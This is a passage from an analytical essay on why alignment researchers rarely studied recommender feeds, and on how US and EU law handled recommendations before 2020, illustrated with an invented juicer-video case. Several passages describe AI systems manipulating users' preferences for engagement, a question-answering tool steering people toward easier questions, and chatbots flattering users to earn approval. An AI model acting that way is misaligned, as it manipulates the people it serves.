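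80,000 Hours put the whole problem at 3 billion QALYs a year, so the last row, taken as it stands, is worth 300,000 to 3 million, roughly the same as the direct benefit. Yet the essay gave the indirect benefit 23 to 26 points on 80,000 Hours' logarithmic scale and the direct benefit 20 to 23. Climate change scored 20 and AI risk 27.

Vendrov wrote beside the calculation that he had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything". According to the essay, the estimated loss of 1 million QALYs could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction, and the 1 to 10% could be 0.1% or 90%.

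The October 2021 correction conceded that the evidence of concrete harm was weak but did not change the estimates. Vendrov wrote in the comments that he should have featured the harms less prominently, since they were not really a crux of the analysis. He was right about the arithmetic, because the 1% is an assumption about how people feel while they use these services, separate from any effect on politics or mental health. But someone who doubts that feeds do harm also has reason to doubt the 1%.

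The essay won a prize from the forum, so the community noticed it. One commenter had discussed aligning recommenders with YouTubers, social scientists, AI safety researchers and others, and reported that after about half an hour essentially all of them admitted they had overlooked its importance. This is one enthusiast's impression, and some of them may have agreed out of politeness, but it is consistent with the contents of the agendas.

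### Other exceptions

Lê Nguyên Hoang, a science communicator based in Lausanne, went further than Vendrov and Nixon. In early 2020 he argued that short-term alignment, mainly of systems like YouTube's, should be the top priority even for people who cared only about AGI. He reasoned that most good causes depend on what people know, and that YouTube's algorithm had more control over this than any other. He supposed that better recommendations about vaccines could prevent a tenth of the 140,000 measles deaths reported for 2018, which would save 14,000 lives in a year. When a reader asked for a comparison with other causes, Hoang cited a Facebook experiment that removed a tenth of the positive or negative posts from some people's feeds and changed the tone of their own posts within a week. That is evidence that feeds influence people, but changing the tone of someone's posts is very different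 from persuading them to vaccinate a child.

Hoang also argued that aligning AGI would take thousands of engineers, managers, politicians and scholars, and he thought they would be easier to recruit for a problem they could already see. He complained that some effective altruists treated short-term work with contempt.

Krueger and Leike, who had both worked on the reward-modeling agenda, studied recommendation with Tegan Maharaj. Early versions of their study circulated in 2019 under the name "self-induced distributional shift", with content recommendation as an example of a system that changes its own inputs. The study was unusual because it treated a feed as a technical alignment problem and included experiments on a simulated feed.

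Stuart Russell did the most to bring recommendation feeds into the public debate about alignment, by arguing in *Human Compatible* that they make users more predictable. In January 2020, Quanta Magazine introduced his research programme with YouTube as its most alarming example of misaligned AI. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had worked with Russell on the off-switch game, told the magazine that he probably wouldn't have chosen YouTube as "the first test case" for using such technology on a massive scale.

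Quanta went on to describe solutions for machines other than recommenders. Russell's group had a robot called Robbie that is unsure whether to book an expensive hotel room. A laboratory in Texas had a two-armed robot learning where to put the forks when laying a table. Self-driving cars had learned to back up slightly at a junction to let human drivers go first. Russell said the two main difficulties for his approach were that people often act against their own preferences and that their preferences change. Both are more pressing for a feed than for a robot laying a table. He also suggested that machines learn "meta-preferences", people's views about which ways of changing their preferences are acceptable. For example, someone might be happy for a good lecture to change their mind but object if a hundred repetitions of a slogan did it.

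In September 2020, Partnership on AI held a workshop on recommenders with 40 researchers, product managers, policy experts, journalists and civil society representatives. Those who ran recommenders said that only 1 or 2% of their users ever adjusted a control, so the default settings had to serve goals other than engagement. One proposal was to pay a panel of users to answer a question every day, and perhaps to use RL to train a recommender to get more positive answers. The answers would be a better measure than clicks, but the incentive that worried Russell would remain, because a system can also get more positive answers by changing what satisfies people.

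The organisation called the practice of aligning recommenders "in its infancy", and its reading list supports that. Under "What is recommender alignment?" it lists three works, all from 2019 or 2020: Russell's book, an article by Hoang on science communication, and a paper by Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell connecting alignment to the engineering of recommenders. Vendrov co-authored the 2021 version of that paper.

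### How people outside the field described feeds

Critics of social media had been describing feeds as systems with a goal for some years, though in different words from alignment researchers. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, spoke of a "race to the bottom of the brain stem" among companies competing for attention. He co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, and Vendrov and Nixon began their essay with a passage from its website. In it, the center says that people talk about the moment when technology will surpass human abilities but overlook a much earlier one, when it "exceeds human vulnerabilities". This is close to an argument about alignment, except that the machine only has to be capable enough to exploit a weakness. The essay's other epigraph was from Chamath Palihapitiya, who had run user growth at Facebook and blamed "dopamine-driven feedback loops" for damaging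 society.

Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer who had worked on YouTube's recommendations, described a system that prioritized watch time above everything else, and he wrote software to record which videos it promoted. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote about what YouTube recommended to her after she watched Donald Trump's rallies. The suggestions included "white supremacist rants" and Holocaust denial, according to Quanta, which recounts the episode without naming her. She found the same escalation on other topics, with jogging videos leading to videos about ultramarathons. She was describing an optimizer that promoted more extreme videos to increase viewing time.

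These critics used terms from psychology and politics, such as attention, addiction, manipulation and radicalization. They usually blamed the company and its advertising revenue, whereas alignment researchers would have looked for a badly specified reward. Vendrov and Nixon wrote that non-profits like Harris's were trying to improve companies' incentives, and knew of none that was working on the technical problem.

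Researchers who specialized in recommender systems used a third vocabulary. The works on Partnership on AI's list refer to relevance, satisfaction, fairness, diversity and user control. A 2018 study of Spotify weighed relevance to the listener against fairness to artists, and a 2019 study tested sliders that let readers adjust a news feed. YouTube engineers divided the ranker's goals into "engagement objectives" and "user satisfaction objectives". Researchers using these terms recognized that clicks are an imperfect measure, but they treated the user's tastes mainly as something to discover or balance against other interests.

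Chen and colleagues, the engineers who put reinforcement learning into YouTube's recommender, came closest to the language of alignment. They wrote of agents, policies and cumulative reward, terms that Leike and colleagues had used a few months earlier to define the alignment problem.

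## Why alignment researchers rarely studied recommenders

Before 2020, few alignment researchers wrote down why they did not study recommender systems. Most of the explicit reasons come from people responding to Vendrov and Nixon's essay, some of them two years later, in 2021. Even if these later arguments are sound, they may not have been anyone's reasons in 2017.

Ignorance may explain some of the neglect before Vendrov and Nixon's essay but little of it afterwards. Between June 2020 and January 2021, three forum posts linked to the essay when discussing problems that effective altruists might be overlooking.

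### A field about future machines

The simplest explanation is that alignment researchers were interested in much more powerful systems. MIRI wrote about superintelligence, and Leike's team designed its gridworlds with very powerful agents in mind. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) observed that studies of superintelligence typically assumed "a rational utility-directed agent", an idea that began as an idealized model of human decision-makers. A recommender that sorts videos by predicted watch time doesn't look much like such an agent.

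This was a good reason for theorists, who could learn little about resistance to shutdown from a ranker that cannot anticipate being shut down. It was a weaker reason for experimenters, because some of the agents they studied, such as one that watered tomatoes on a small grid, were no closer to superintelligence than YouTube's recommender was.

Gridworlds had an advantage over feeds because their designers wrote the hidden performance function themselves, so they could measure exactly how far an agent's behaviour departed from what they wanted. On a feed, nobody knows what an hour of viewing was worth to the viewer. One commenter on the 2019 essay thought that aligning recommenders might be harder than aligning AGI, because people would have to get the objective right without an AGI to help them, and because content creators respond to every change in the ranking with new tactics. The commenter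 saw this difficulty as a reason to practise on feeds, but a researcher with an untested idea could just as reasonably have seen it as a reason to start with gridworlds.

### Companies were expected to fix their own products

Effective altruists favour problems that few people are working on. Vendrov and Nixon called "lack of neglectedness" the most serious objection to their own proposal. They thought companies would inevitably align their recommenders, so outsiders could only make this happen sooner. A commenter said that people who build recommenders probably knew about the problem already, so a newcomer would just replace someone equally aware of it. The commenter would reconsider if a survey showed that these people were unaware of the risks or too optimistic about them.

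Recommender alignment was not clearly less neglected than AGI alignment by headcount. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that fewer than 100 people worked on it full-time. The $10 million a year then spent on AGI alignment would have paid for about 50 people at $200,000 each. The argument that recommender alignment was less neglected therefore depended on what companies would do next.

YouTube gave reason for optimism in 2019, having moved from clicks to watch time, added surveys and begun demoting borderline videos. But one reader of the essay recalled that ten years earlier, Netflix's recommender had seemed to focus almost entirely on users' ratings of films, which had helped this reader find good ones. It had since adopted metrics that served viewers less well. Vendrov himself thought Facebook had no switch for turning off inflammatory political news because 99% of users would never touch it, so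 it would not affect any metric the company tracked and no engineer had an incentive to build it. His explanation is hard to reconcile with the claim that aligned recommenders were inevitable.

Another commenter called the issue "a coordination / political problem", because the algorithms were already doing what their creators intended. If so, expecting companies to fix their feeds was a mistake, but technical researchers may still have been right to work on something else. The best evidence that companies would hold back is that Facebook weakened its own fixes, but this became public only after 2019.

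### Shah's objections

By October 2021, Rohin Shah had made the most detailed case against working on recommenders, in comments on the essay. He began with the four links that Vendrov and Nixon had given as evidence of harm. Two were news articles, which he ignored on principle. The third was a study of what users believe about Facebook's algorithm, and he could not see what it had to do with harm to relationships. The fourth linked phones to reduced cognitive capacity, but he thought email could just as easily be to blame. He was unsure whether recommenders caused a major problem.

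Shah then argued that the scale of these systems did not make up for the lack of a clear problem to fix, because there would be "huge sign uncertainty on the impact of any given change", meaning that a change might do harm as easily as good. Suppose a change to the major feeds would either add or remove 1 million QALYs a year. If both outcomes are equally likely, its expected value is zero, however many people use the feeds. If the chance of improvement is 55%, the expected value is (0.55 − 0.45) × 1 million = 100,000 QALYs a year, which is still a lot. Shah's objection therefore holds only if researchers have almost no idea which changes would help.

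Vendrov expected some changes, such as optimizing for people's considered judgment or letting researchers inspect the systems, to be good in most circumstances, whether or not recommenders were causing harm. Shah replied that even inspection could backfire. In his scenario, researchers would find gender biases, the company would have to scrap the recommender because every algorithm is biased by some measure, and everyone would be worse off. This is possible, but companies can limit the damage by trying most changes on a small group of users and reversing them if necessary.

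Shah also asked why altruists should expect to do better than a company's own staff. Altruists would have an advantage if the company's incentives diverged from what was good for people, but he wanted evidence that this divergence had actual consequences.

In a separate post, Shah criticized an interview with Tristan Harris on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The interviewer pointed out that WhatsApp has no recommender or adverts but has also had terrible effects, which suggests that recommenders may not be the cause. Harris agreed that WhatsApp was terrible, as if this supported his case. He also treated changes by technology companies as proof that their critics were right. Shah thought the changes could equally show that companies give in to public pressure, whether or not the problem is serious.

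One reader argued that social media companies had an incentive to invest billions in RL agents that keep people on their platforms, and that this was an obvious reason for concern. Shah thought the argument was enough to raise the hypothesis but not to conclude that it was likely true. He considered armchair theories about complicated questions "only slightly better than a monkey throwing darts."

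Shah's doubts about harm were reasonable on the evidence of 2019. Later experiments found modest and mixed effects, which fit his doubts better than they fit the essay's opening claims. But he applied a demanding standard, given that the case for worrying about AGI also rested mostly on theory at the time. One could reply that the stakes with AGI were higher and that nobody could collect data on machines that did not exist. Feeds did exist, though, so weak evidence about them was also a reason to collect more. The agendas of 2014 to 2018 contain no review of the evidence on feeds or judgment that it was too weak, so Shah's argument justifies the neglect better than it explains it.

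His argument about priorities is stronger because it doesn't depend on how much harm feeds do. He wrote that someone who mainly wants to align AGI should do whatever seems best for that, and he did not expect this to be work on recommenders. The two kinds of work need overlapping skills, so few people would be better suited to recommenders than to working on AGI directly. Whether he was right depends on how much of what researchers learned from feeds would apply to aligning AGI. Shah expected little of it to apply because recommenders don't make plans, while Vendrov and Nixon expected more because testing ideas on deployed systems would quickly expose the bad ones.

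### Tools, agents and services

Some people in the field had long distinguished AI that acts from AI that advises. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the term "tool AI" to a 2011 discussion between Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn. Karnofsky used the distinction to criticize the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. His example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but has no "utility" it seeks to maximize. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, he agreed that an AGI built as an agent would be dangerous but thought nobody needed to build one.

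Like Google Maps, a feed presents options and leaves the decision to a person. But a driver chooses the destination and can tell whether the route led there, while the company behind a feed chooses its objective, which the viewer usually can't see. A recommendation may also change what the viewer wants next, whereas a route doesn't change where the driver wants to go. YouTube's REINFORCE policy had something close to a utility, because its training increased a sum of rewards.

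A system called a tool can still be unsafe. Gwern points out that a system that only answers questions might manipulate people into asking easier ones, or might simplify the world to make it easier to predict. The second possibility generalizes Russell's argument about social media users.

It is hard to tell how much this distinction contributed to the neglect. Karnofsky was arguing about which kind of AGI to build, not which existing products to study. In the main agendas, the closest parallel is Amodei and colleagues' remark that systems that only make recommendations can do relatively little harm. Shah's point about planning is similar but came later.

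Drexler's alternative to the agent model would have covered recommenders. According to EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*, he treated agents as one kind of product that AI developers can offer, and did not think progress in AI had to depend on them. In the abstract of *Reframing superintelligence*, he proposed looking at how people develop AI systems, what services the systems perform and what they make possible. For a feed, that would include the engineers and their A/B tests as well as the ranking model. But Drexler's report came out in 2019, too late to influence the earlier agendas.

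### Access to the systems

A researcher in 2017 could run an Atari game or a gridworld on an ordinary computer, but only YouTube's staff could train a policy on YouTube's logs. Vendrov and Nixon wrote that recommender systems hold the largest collections of real human decisions, and companies kept most of this data private. Researchers did have public sets of ratings, including those from the Netflix Prize, a contest in the 2000s to predict how people would rate films. They could use ratings to check whether a prediction was accurate, but not to learn how a recommendation affected the person who followed it. *Beyond Algorethics* (2025), a paper on the ethics of recommenders, still lists proprietary and privacy concerns as limits on outside scrutiny.

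Lack of access was a very good reason for researchers who wanted to experiment on a live feed to study something else. They could still study recommenders in other ways. Krueger and colleagues simulated a feed, and two teams audited YouTube from outside in 2019. DeepMind's researchers belonged to the same corporate group as YouTube, but that did not necessarily give them access to its logs or permission to publish. This explanation is an inference from the researchers' circumstances, since they did not give lack of access as a reason in their agendas.

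### Other people's subject

Other researchers were already studying recommenders. One commenter on the essay pointed to work on fair ranking, which aims to protect the interests of the people or things a system ranks, such as job applicants. Human-computer interaction researchers studied controls and interfaces, and specialists in recommender systems had their own conferences and metrics.

Later collaborations suggest that alignment researchers could not have done the work alone. Stray and colleagues presented the first version of their paper on recommender alignment at a 2020 workshop on participatory machine learning, and drew on welfare economics and bioethics as well as alignment. In their 2022 synthesis, Stray and a group of co-authors say that the subject "critically depends" on fields such as psychology, policy and law. The group included people from Meta, Google, Spotify, the BBC,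 a psychiatry department and Russell's centre at Berkeley.

In 2019, however, this division of labour left a gap. It made sense for alignment researchers to leave fairness towards musicians to other fields, but not the question of when training gives a system an incentive to change its users. That question came from alignment research, and few people in other fields had the concepts to ask it. Recommender specialists had spent years competing for small gains in predictive accuracy. YouTube's engineers lengthened the reward horizon and measured engagement, but did not report whether viewers' interests changed.

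### Employers

Some alignment researchers worked for companies that ran large recommenders. This may have discouraged them from studying recommenders, but the best evidence for that concerns a single paper. Vendrov and Nixon stated in their 2019 essay that the views were their own and not their employers'. They then worked on the paper with Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell, but the 2020 version did not name Vendrov or Nixon. A footnote in the 2021 version says that earlier versions withheld their names "by determination of their employer."

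The employer was Google, judging by a Reuters investigation that Business Recorder published as *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020). Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics", including systems that recommend or personalize web content. Three employees said the review began in June 2020. Shortly before the paper came out, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. The authors removed all references to Google products, including YouTube, which an earlier draft had mentioned. That draft had also raised concerns that recommenders could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarization. The published version instead said that they could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity.

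Google declined to comment, and Reuters could not determine why the paper left out the names of Google's researchers. The later footnote shows that their employer made the decision but not why. The published paper kept some criticism after the review, warning that optimizing for time spent in an app could increase addiction and citing earlier work on reducing polarization.

This is good evidence that a company influenced what its staff published about aligning recommenders, but not that anyone avoided the subject. The review began a year after the essay, so it can't explain the earlier agendas. It also can't explain why people at MIRI or in universities chose other topics. Funding from technology companies did not always prevent such work. *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, a Partnership on AI post about the harm that optimizing for the wrong metric can do, discloses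 that Facebook and Google fund the organisation.

### Looking back

*Are we dropping the ball on recommendation AIs*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, tentatively answers yes. Vendrov and Nixon had emphasized shared technical problems, but this post argues that bad recommendations leave politicians misinformed, and that misinformed politicians could make catastrophic decisions about advanced AI. It suggests working on recommenders to people who expect advanced AI to be more than ten years away. For anyone who expects it sooner, this concedes much of Shah's argument about priorities.

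One reader was surprised that the post had attracted so little interest, but doubted how much anyone could do. Tournesol, a non-profit that asks volunteers which YouTube videos should be recommended more, was struggling to grow even though its software seemed mature. Another reader replied that people had once had the same doubts about pressuring companies over AGI safety, but that doing so had turned out to be more feasible than expected.

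The original idea persists. Griffith's *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations* discusses a design sketch by the research group Forethought for recommenders that optimize for what users, days or weeks later, would endorse having seen. Vendrov and Nixon had proposed much the same goal. *Forecasting the future of recommender*, a discussion by the forecasting group Sentinel, covers both personalized AI companions and long-horizon RL in recommenders.

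Readers of the LessWrong post also compared feeds with Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play characters. One reader expected such products to optimize for some measure of human interaction and to exploit people's biases in the process. The same concern applies to any chatbot trained on users' approval, because a flattering answer can get a high rating without helping the person, just as a misleading thumbnail can get a click.

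Chatbots provide some support for the view that alignment researchers were right to neglect recommenders. Reward modeling, which Leike's team had studied with games and simulated robots, became a standard part of training chatbots, so direct work on agents proved useful without research on feeds. Nobody could be sure of that in 2019. But chatbot developers also faced the problem of measuring what is good for people by what they approve of, which platforms had years of experience with.

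Alignment researchers have studied flattery in chatbots, which they call sycophancy, much more than they studied clickbait in feeds. In both cases the company had a commercial reason to please its users, and researchers could have left it to fix the problem itself. But language models looked like a step towards AGI, and outsiders could question them directly or download some of them. This suggests that researchers rarely studied feeds more because they were interested in future machines and lacked access to feeds than because they expected companies to solve the problem. The comparison is rough, because the field also had far more people and money by the time it turned to chatbots.

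## What the law could attach to before 2020

Alignment researchers mostly left recommenders to others, but judges had to decide what a recommendation was whenever someone sued over one. Two American appeals courts did so in the summer of 2019. In Europe, several laws applied to recommenders, though none was written mainly for feeds.

An invented case shows which part of a recommender system each of these laws covered. In October 2019, a man in Marseille who sells juicers uploads a YouTube video claiming that a month of juice cured his diabetes, with a link to his shop. YouTube's software predicts that Ruth, in New York, and Claire, in Lyon, will watch it for a long time, and puts it at the top of their homepages. Each woman watches it and a dozen similar videos over the next few weeks, stops taking her insulin and ends up in hospital.

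### Content and its publisher in American law

To sue YouTube for steering her to the video, Ruth would have to overcome Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Its main rule, in the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, bars anyone from treating the provider of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. YouTube runs such a service and the juicer seller provided the video, so Ruth can sue the seller but probably not YouTube.

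Congress passed the rule after a New York court held in 1995 that the online service Prodigy, by removing some offensive messages, had become the publisher of the ones it left up. Courts then interpreted the rule broadly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230*, an influential early ruling barred lawsuits over the decisions that editors have always made. Its examples were running an item, taking it down, delaying it and changing it, but not ranking it.

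Congress defined the services that Section 230 protects to include providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" or organize it. A feed ranker fits that description well, but the definition only protects its provider. The section's one duty is to tell new customers that they can buy parental controls. Congress also declared a policy of encouraging technology that maximizes users' control over what they receive, but did not require anyone to provide it.

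A company loses its protection for content that it helps to create or develop. *Force v. Facebook, Inc.* (2019), a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, discusses two earlier examples. LeadClick, an advertising business, told other companies how to edit fake news stories that promoted weight-loss products. The website Roommates.com required people to answer discriminatory questions from a fixed list of answers. Ruth might have a case if YouTube had advised the juicer seller on how to describe his cure, but it only found him an audience.

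### Two rulings on recommendations

The plaintiffs in *Force* argued that finding the audience was enough. They were victims of Hamas attacks in Israel between 2014 and 2016, or relatives of victims, and they sued Facebook under American anti-terrorism law, accusing it of assisting Hamas. They alleged that Facebook's algorithms had put posts encouraging attacks into the attackers' news feeds. Facebook asked the court to dismiss the case before either side had gathered evidence, so the judges had to assume that this allegation was true.

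Two of the three judges ruled for Facebook on 31 July 2019. Judge Christopher Droney wrote that publishing has always matched information with readers. A website recommends an article more strongly by putting it on the homepage than by putting it elsewhere, and websites had long chosen content by a visitor's location or language. Facebook's algorithms might make more and better matches, but he saw no sense in taking immunity away from publishers for becoming good at publishing. He also found that it made no difference that software made the choice.

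The plaintiffs also raised Facebook's objective, arguing that it suggested whatever it believed would make people use the site as much as possible. Droney answered that this was just Facebook "vigorously fulfilling its role as a publisher". The judges did not rule on the merits of a claim closer to Russell's, that the algorithms were "designed to radicalize". They treated it as waived because the plaintiffs had left it out of their complaints and hardly developed it on appeal.

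Droney also relied on the algorithms being "neutral". They used the same objective factors to match posts to people, whether the posts were about soccer, Picasso or plumbers, and the plaintiffs hadn't plausibly alleged that Facebook promoted terrorist posts primarily because of their subject. A ranker trained on engagement is neutral in this sense because it applies one objective to every item, but it can still heavily favour some kinds of content, as Facebook's 2018 formula did. Under this test, a company that optimized for engagement and ignored what the posts were about faced little legal risk.

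Chief Judge Robert Katzmann dissented in part, arguing that Section 230 protects a company only against claims that treat it as the publisher of somebody else's information. When Facebook suggested friends, groups and events, he reasoned, it was telling users that they would like them, which was its own message, and it was building networks of people. Facebook could have stopped introducing terrorists to each other without removing any posts. Katzmann compared Facebook to an acquaintance who reads everything you have written, then calls to recommend another author and gives you her photo, contact details and works. You might call that acquaintance a matchmaker, but you wouldn't say he had published her books.

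Later critics of the majority have often cited this dissent, but it wouldn't have helped Ruth. Katzmann wrote in a footnote that the news feed algorithm would remain immune under his analysis, and so would the video recommender, given how little the complaint said about it. He went on to describe the harm he thought such systems did, citing YouTube's 70% figure and the New York Times article about Caleb Cain, and suggested that Congress might reconsider the law. Even if plaintiffs had overcome immunity using his theory, they might still have faced a free speech defence, because a company can claim constitutional protection for a recommendation if it is the company's own message.

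In *Second Circuit Issues Powerful Section 230 Win to Facebook*, the law professor Eric Goldman thought the decision in *Force v. Facebook* should end any remaining hope for lawsuits that accuse social media companies of materially supporting terrorists. The Cato Institute's *Force v. Facebook Revisited* later defended the decision against critics who consider it wrong or unjust.

Three weeks after *Force*, a court in California reached the same result in a case about a site that used machine learning. Wesley Greer, who was addicted to opioids, asked in a group on the website Experience Project where he could buy heroin. The site emailed him when a dealer posted there, and he died in August 2015 after buying heroin laced with fentanyl. His mother sued the operator, whose software analysed people's posts and recommended groups to them. She alleged that the software had steered her son to groups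 about heroin. In *Dyroff v. The Ultimate Software Group, Inc*, Judge Dorothy Nelson (2019) wrote for a unanimous panel that recommendations and notifications are tools for communicating other people's content and "are not content in and of themselves."

Nelson also rejected the mother's claim that the site had a duty to warn Greer. In California, a defendant generally has a duty of care if it makes someone's position worse, but not if it merely fails to help. She reasoned that the site hadn't made Greer's position worse, because it used the same functions for every group. That inference is weak, since a function can be harmless to people who like dogs and dangerous to someone looking for heroin. The ruling still mattered because it meant a claim like Ruth's could fail even without Section 230. Goldman's *A Significant Section 230 Defense Win in the Ninth Circuit* makes this point about duty-of-care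 arguments in general.

A note in the Golden Gate University Law Review, *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group, Inc*, argues that the judges applied the law correctly but never adequately defined "content-neutral", the term both parts of the ruling depended on. The Supreme Court could have clarified the term, but on 18 May 2020 it declined to hear the case (SCOTUSblog, *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group Inc*).

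### Hosts in European law

Claire's claim against YouTube would begin with the E-Commerce Directive, which the EU adopted in 2000. It protects hosts, companies that store information at a user's request. A host is not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, provided it quickly removes or blocks the material once it finds out. Member states also may not require hosts to monitor everything they store. The protection is narrower than Section 230's, because a French court could hold YouTube liable if YouTube knew the juice video was illegal and left it up.

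These rules all concern a stored item. If YouTube removed the video after a complaint, it would have met its duty, even if the recommender put another miracle-cure video on Claire's homepage an hour later. A misleading video also isn't necessarily illegal.

European law gave plaintiffs an argument that American law did not. In a 2011 case about counterfeit goods on eBay, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company could lose its protection from liability by playing an active role, for example by optimizing the presentation of sellers' offers or promoting them. Claire's lawyer could have argued that YouTube played a similar role by placing a video at the top of her homepage. By the end of 2019, the court had not decided whether automated video recommendations counted as an active role. Winning that argument would only have removed YouTube's protection, and Claire would still have needed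 another law that made YouTube liable.

### The viewer's data

The recommender chose the video by predicting Claire's interests from her viewing history, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats this as profiling. YouTube therefore needed a legal basis for using the data. It could ask for her consent, argue that it needed the data to perform its contract with her, or rely on a legitimate interest of its own that her interests did not outweigh.

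Claire's rights depended on which legal basis YouTube chose for using her data. If a company relies on its legitimate interests, a user can object on grounds specific to their situation, and the company must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Claire could have written that she has diabetes and that videos about cures endanger her. If the company relies on its contract, this right doesn't apply. Facebook's terms of service in 2019, as the Second Circuit quoted them, offered users "a personalized experience", and a company with such terms could argue that it had promised to personalize the feed. Users can object unconditionally to profiling for direct marketing. It would therefore have been easier for Claire to stop YouTube from using her profile to show her advertisements for juicers than to stop it from recommending the juicer seller's video.

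Article 22 comes closer to covering recommendations, but still fits them poorly. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decision has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Nobody at YouTube chose Claire's videos, so the processing was automated, but it is harder to show that any one recommendation affected her that much. The regulation's own examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. In each, a single decision denies a person something they wanted, whereas Claire could have scrolled past a video that was ranked above another.

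The harm in her case came from a dozen videos recommended over several weeks, and it is hard to say which recommendation was the "decision." Each one was trivial, though together they may have affected her more than a refused loan would have. If they are counted together, the "decision" is a long series of small choices, each of which depended on what she did after the previous one.

European data protection authorities left some room for such a claim. In guidelines on Article 22, finalised in February 2018, they wrote that targeted advertising usually doesn't affect people significantly enough for the article to apply, but that it might if it exploits a known vulnerability. Their example was someone in financial difficulty who regularly sees advertisements for high-interest loans. Claire's situation is similar, though most people's feeds of football highlights and cookery clips are not.

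Even if a user had won under Article 22, the remedy would have been awkward. Where the article's exceptions permit an automated decision, for instance because a contract requires it, a person may ask for a human to intervene and may contest the result. That works for a loan decision, but a homepage changes with every visit, so a member of staff would have had to review a list that no longer existed. The GDPR's explicit right to meaningful information about the "logic involved" in a decision is also tied mainly to Article 22, so a feed outside the article was largely outside that right too.

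Two other duties came closer to covering the system as a whole. A company must collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", but a stated purpose didn't have to specify the ranker's objective. YouTube could truthfully give its purpose as recommending videos whether it trained the ranker on clicks, watch time or survey answers. A company must also assess the risks in advance if its processing is likely to endanger people's rights and freedoms. This assessment could have covered what a ranker trained on watch time does to someone like Claire, but the company carried it out itself and didn't have to publish it.

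### Sellers, buyers and rankings

A 2005 EU directive on unfair commercial practices bans traders from falsely claiming that a product can cure an illness. This covered the juicer seller but not YouTube, which made no such claim. The directive also has a general ban on practices that fall short of professional diligence and are likely to distort what an average consumer buys. But Claire bought nothing from YouTube, and in 2019 it would have been hard to argue that watching another free video was a purchasing decision.

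In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. By statute, a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This test doesn't mention content or data, so in principle the commission could have applied it to a training objective. Ruth's hospital stay is a substantial injury. YouTube would have replied that she could have avoided it by closing the app or asking her doctor, and that recommendations help many people find videos they like. The commission had also said in a 1980 policy statement that emotional harm would not ordinarily be enough, which left out most of what people complained about in feeds, such as anger and wasted evenings. Deception would have been easier to prove if a company had lied about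 the purpose of its ranking, but a company that gave no details ran little risk of a deception claim.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019) explicitly addresses ranking. It protects businesses that reach their customers through platforms, on the grounds that they depend on the platforms and have little bargaining power. *Article 2 Definitions* defines ranking as the relative prominence given to goods or services, whatever technology produces it. According to Better Regulation's *Article 5 Ranking*, a platform must state in its terms the main parameters that determine ranking and the reasons for their relative importance.

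The juice video might not have counted. The regulation lists social media among the services it covers, but a service must aim to bring about transactions between businesses and consumers, and doing so as a marginal feature is not enough. A shop that sells through its Facebook page is a clearer case than a man with a link under his video. The regulation also did not yet apply in October 2019.

If the EU rules had covered the video's maker, and YouTube's software had demoted his video as a false cure, he might have been entitled to a statement of reasons and a chance to complain, because the rules counted lowering a business's ranking among the restrictions a platform had to explain. They gave no rights to Ruth, who lives in New York. They also gave none to Claire, even though she was the one in hospital, because the preamble leaves the direct effects of platforms on consumers to other EU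 law.

Article 5 comes closest, of the rules discussed here, to requiring a company to disclose part of its objective, because the points in a scoring formula are parameters that determine ranking. Facebook might have had to tell businesses that comments counted for more than likes, and why. It could probably have left out the ratio, since the article exempts platforms from disclosing their algorithms. The article also did not require a company to disclose its reward horizon or its launch metrics.

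### Broadcasters

If a television channel had shown the juicer seller's film as an advertisement, Claire could have complained to the French broadcasting regulator. EU media law forbids advertising that encourages behaviour harmful to health and holds the channel responsible. American broadcasters need a licence from the Federal Communications Commission and must serve the public interest to keep it. Their duties include giving rival election candidates equal opportunities, airing some educational programmes for children, and keeping indecent material out of the daytime and early evening.

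The United States justified regulating broadcasters on the grounds that frequencies are scarce. Only a few stations can broadcast in a city without interfering with each other, so the government licenses them and may attach conditions. The Supreme Court accepted this argument for broadcasting in 1969 but declined to extend it to the internet in 1997, because anyone could publish there. Katzmann argued that Congress had made a similar distinction in 1996, giving telephones and broadcasting careful attention while treating the internet as an "afterthought" that came up mostly because of worries about children and pornography. The majority disputed his account.

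By 2019 the scarce resource was space at the top of a homepage, and one company decided what went there. That is a reason to treat a feed more like a broadcast channel, but a feed is much harder to check in advance. A broadcaster picks a few dozen programmes a day and can watch each of them first. YouTube's software picked different videos for each of more than a billion people, from a collection too large for any staff to watch. A duty to check every video would have forced YouTube to close the site or limit it to approved uploads.

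In November 2018, the EU extended its media directive to video-sharing platforms, and member states had until September 2020 to put the changes into national law. The directive defined these platforms as services whose provider isn't editorially responsible for the videos but does determine how they are organized, "including by automatic means or algorithms", in particular by displaying, tagging and sequencing them. As in Section 230, though, algorithms are part of the definition of who is covered. The platforms' duties were to protect children from harmful videos, and everyone from incitement to hatred or violence and certain criminal material, with measures such as age checks, reporting tools and parental controls. None of the measures required a platform to change what its ranking optimized.

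### The objective as a legal object

None of these rules regulated the training objective. They covered the recommender in part, as a publisher or host of speech, a user of personal data, or a place where businesses meet customers. For the juicer seller's video, that meant duties about the claim in it, the viewing history used to recommend it, and possibly the seller's place in the ranking. YouTube could have met all of these duties while still training its models to maximize viewing time.

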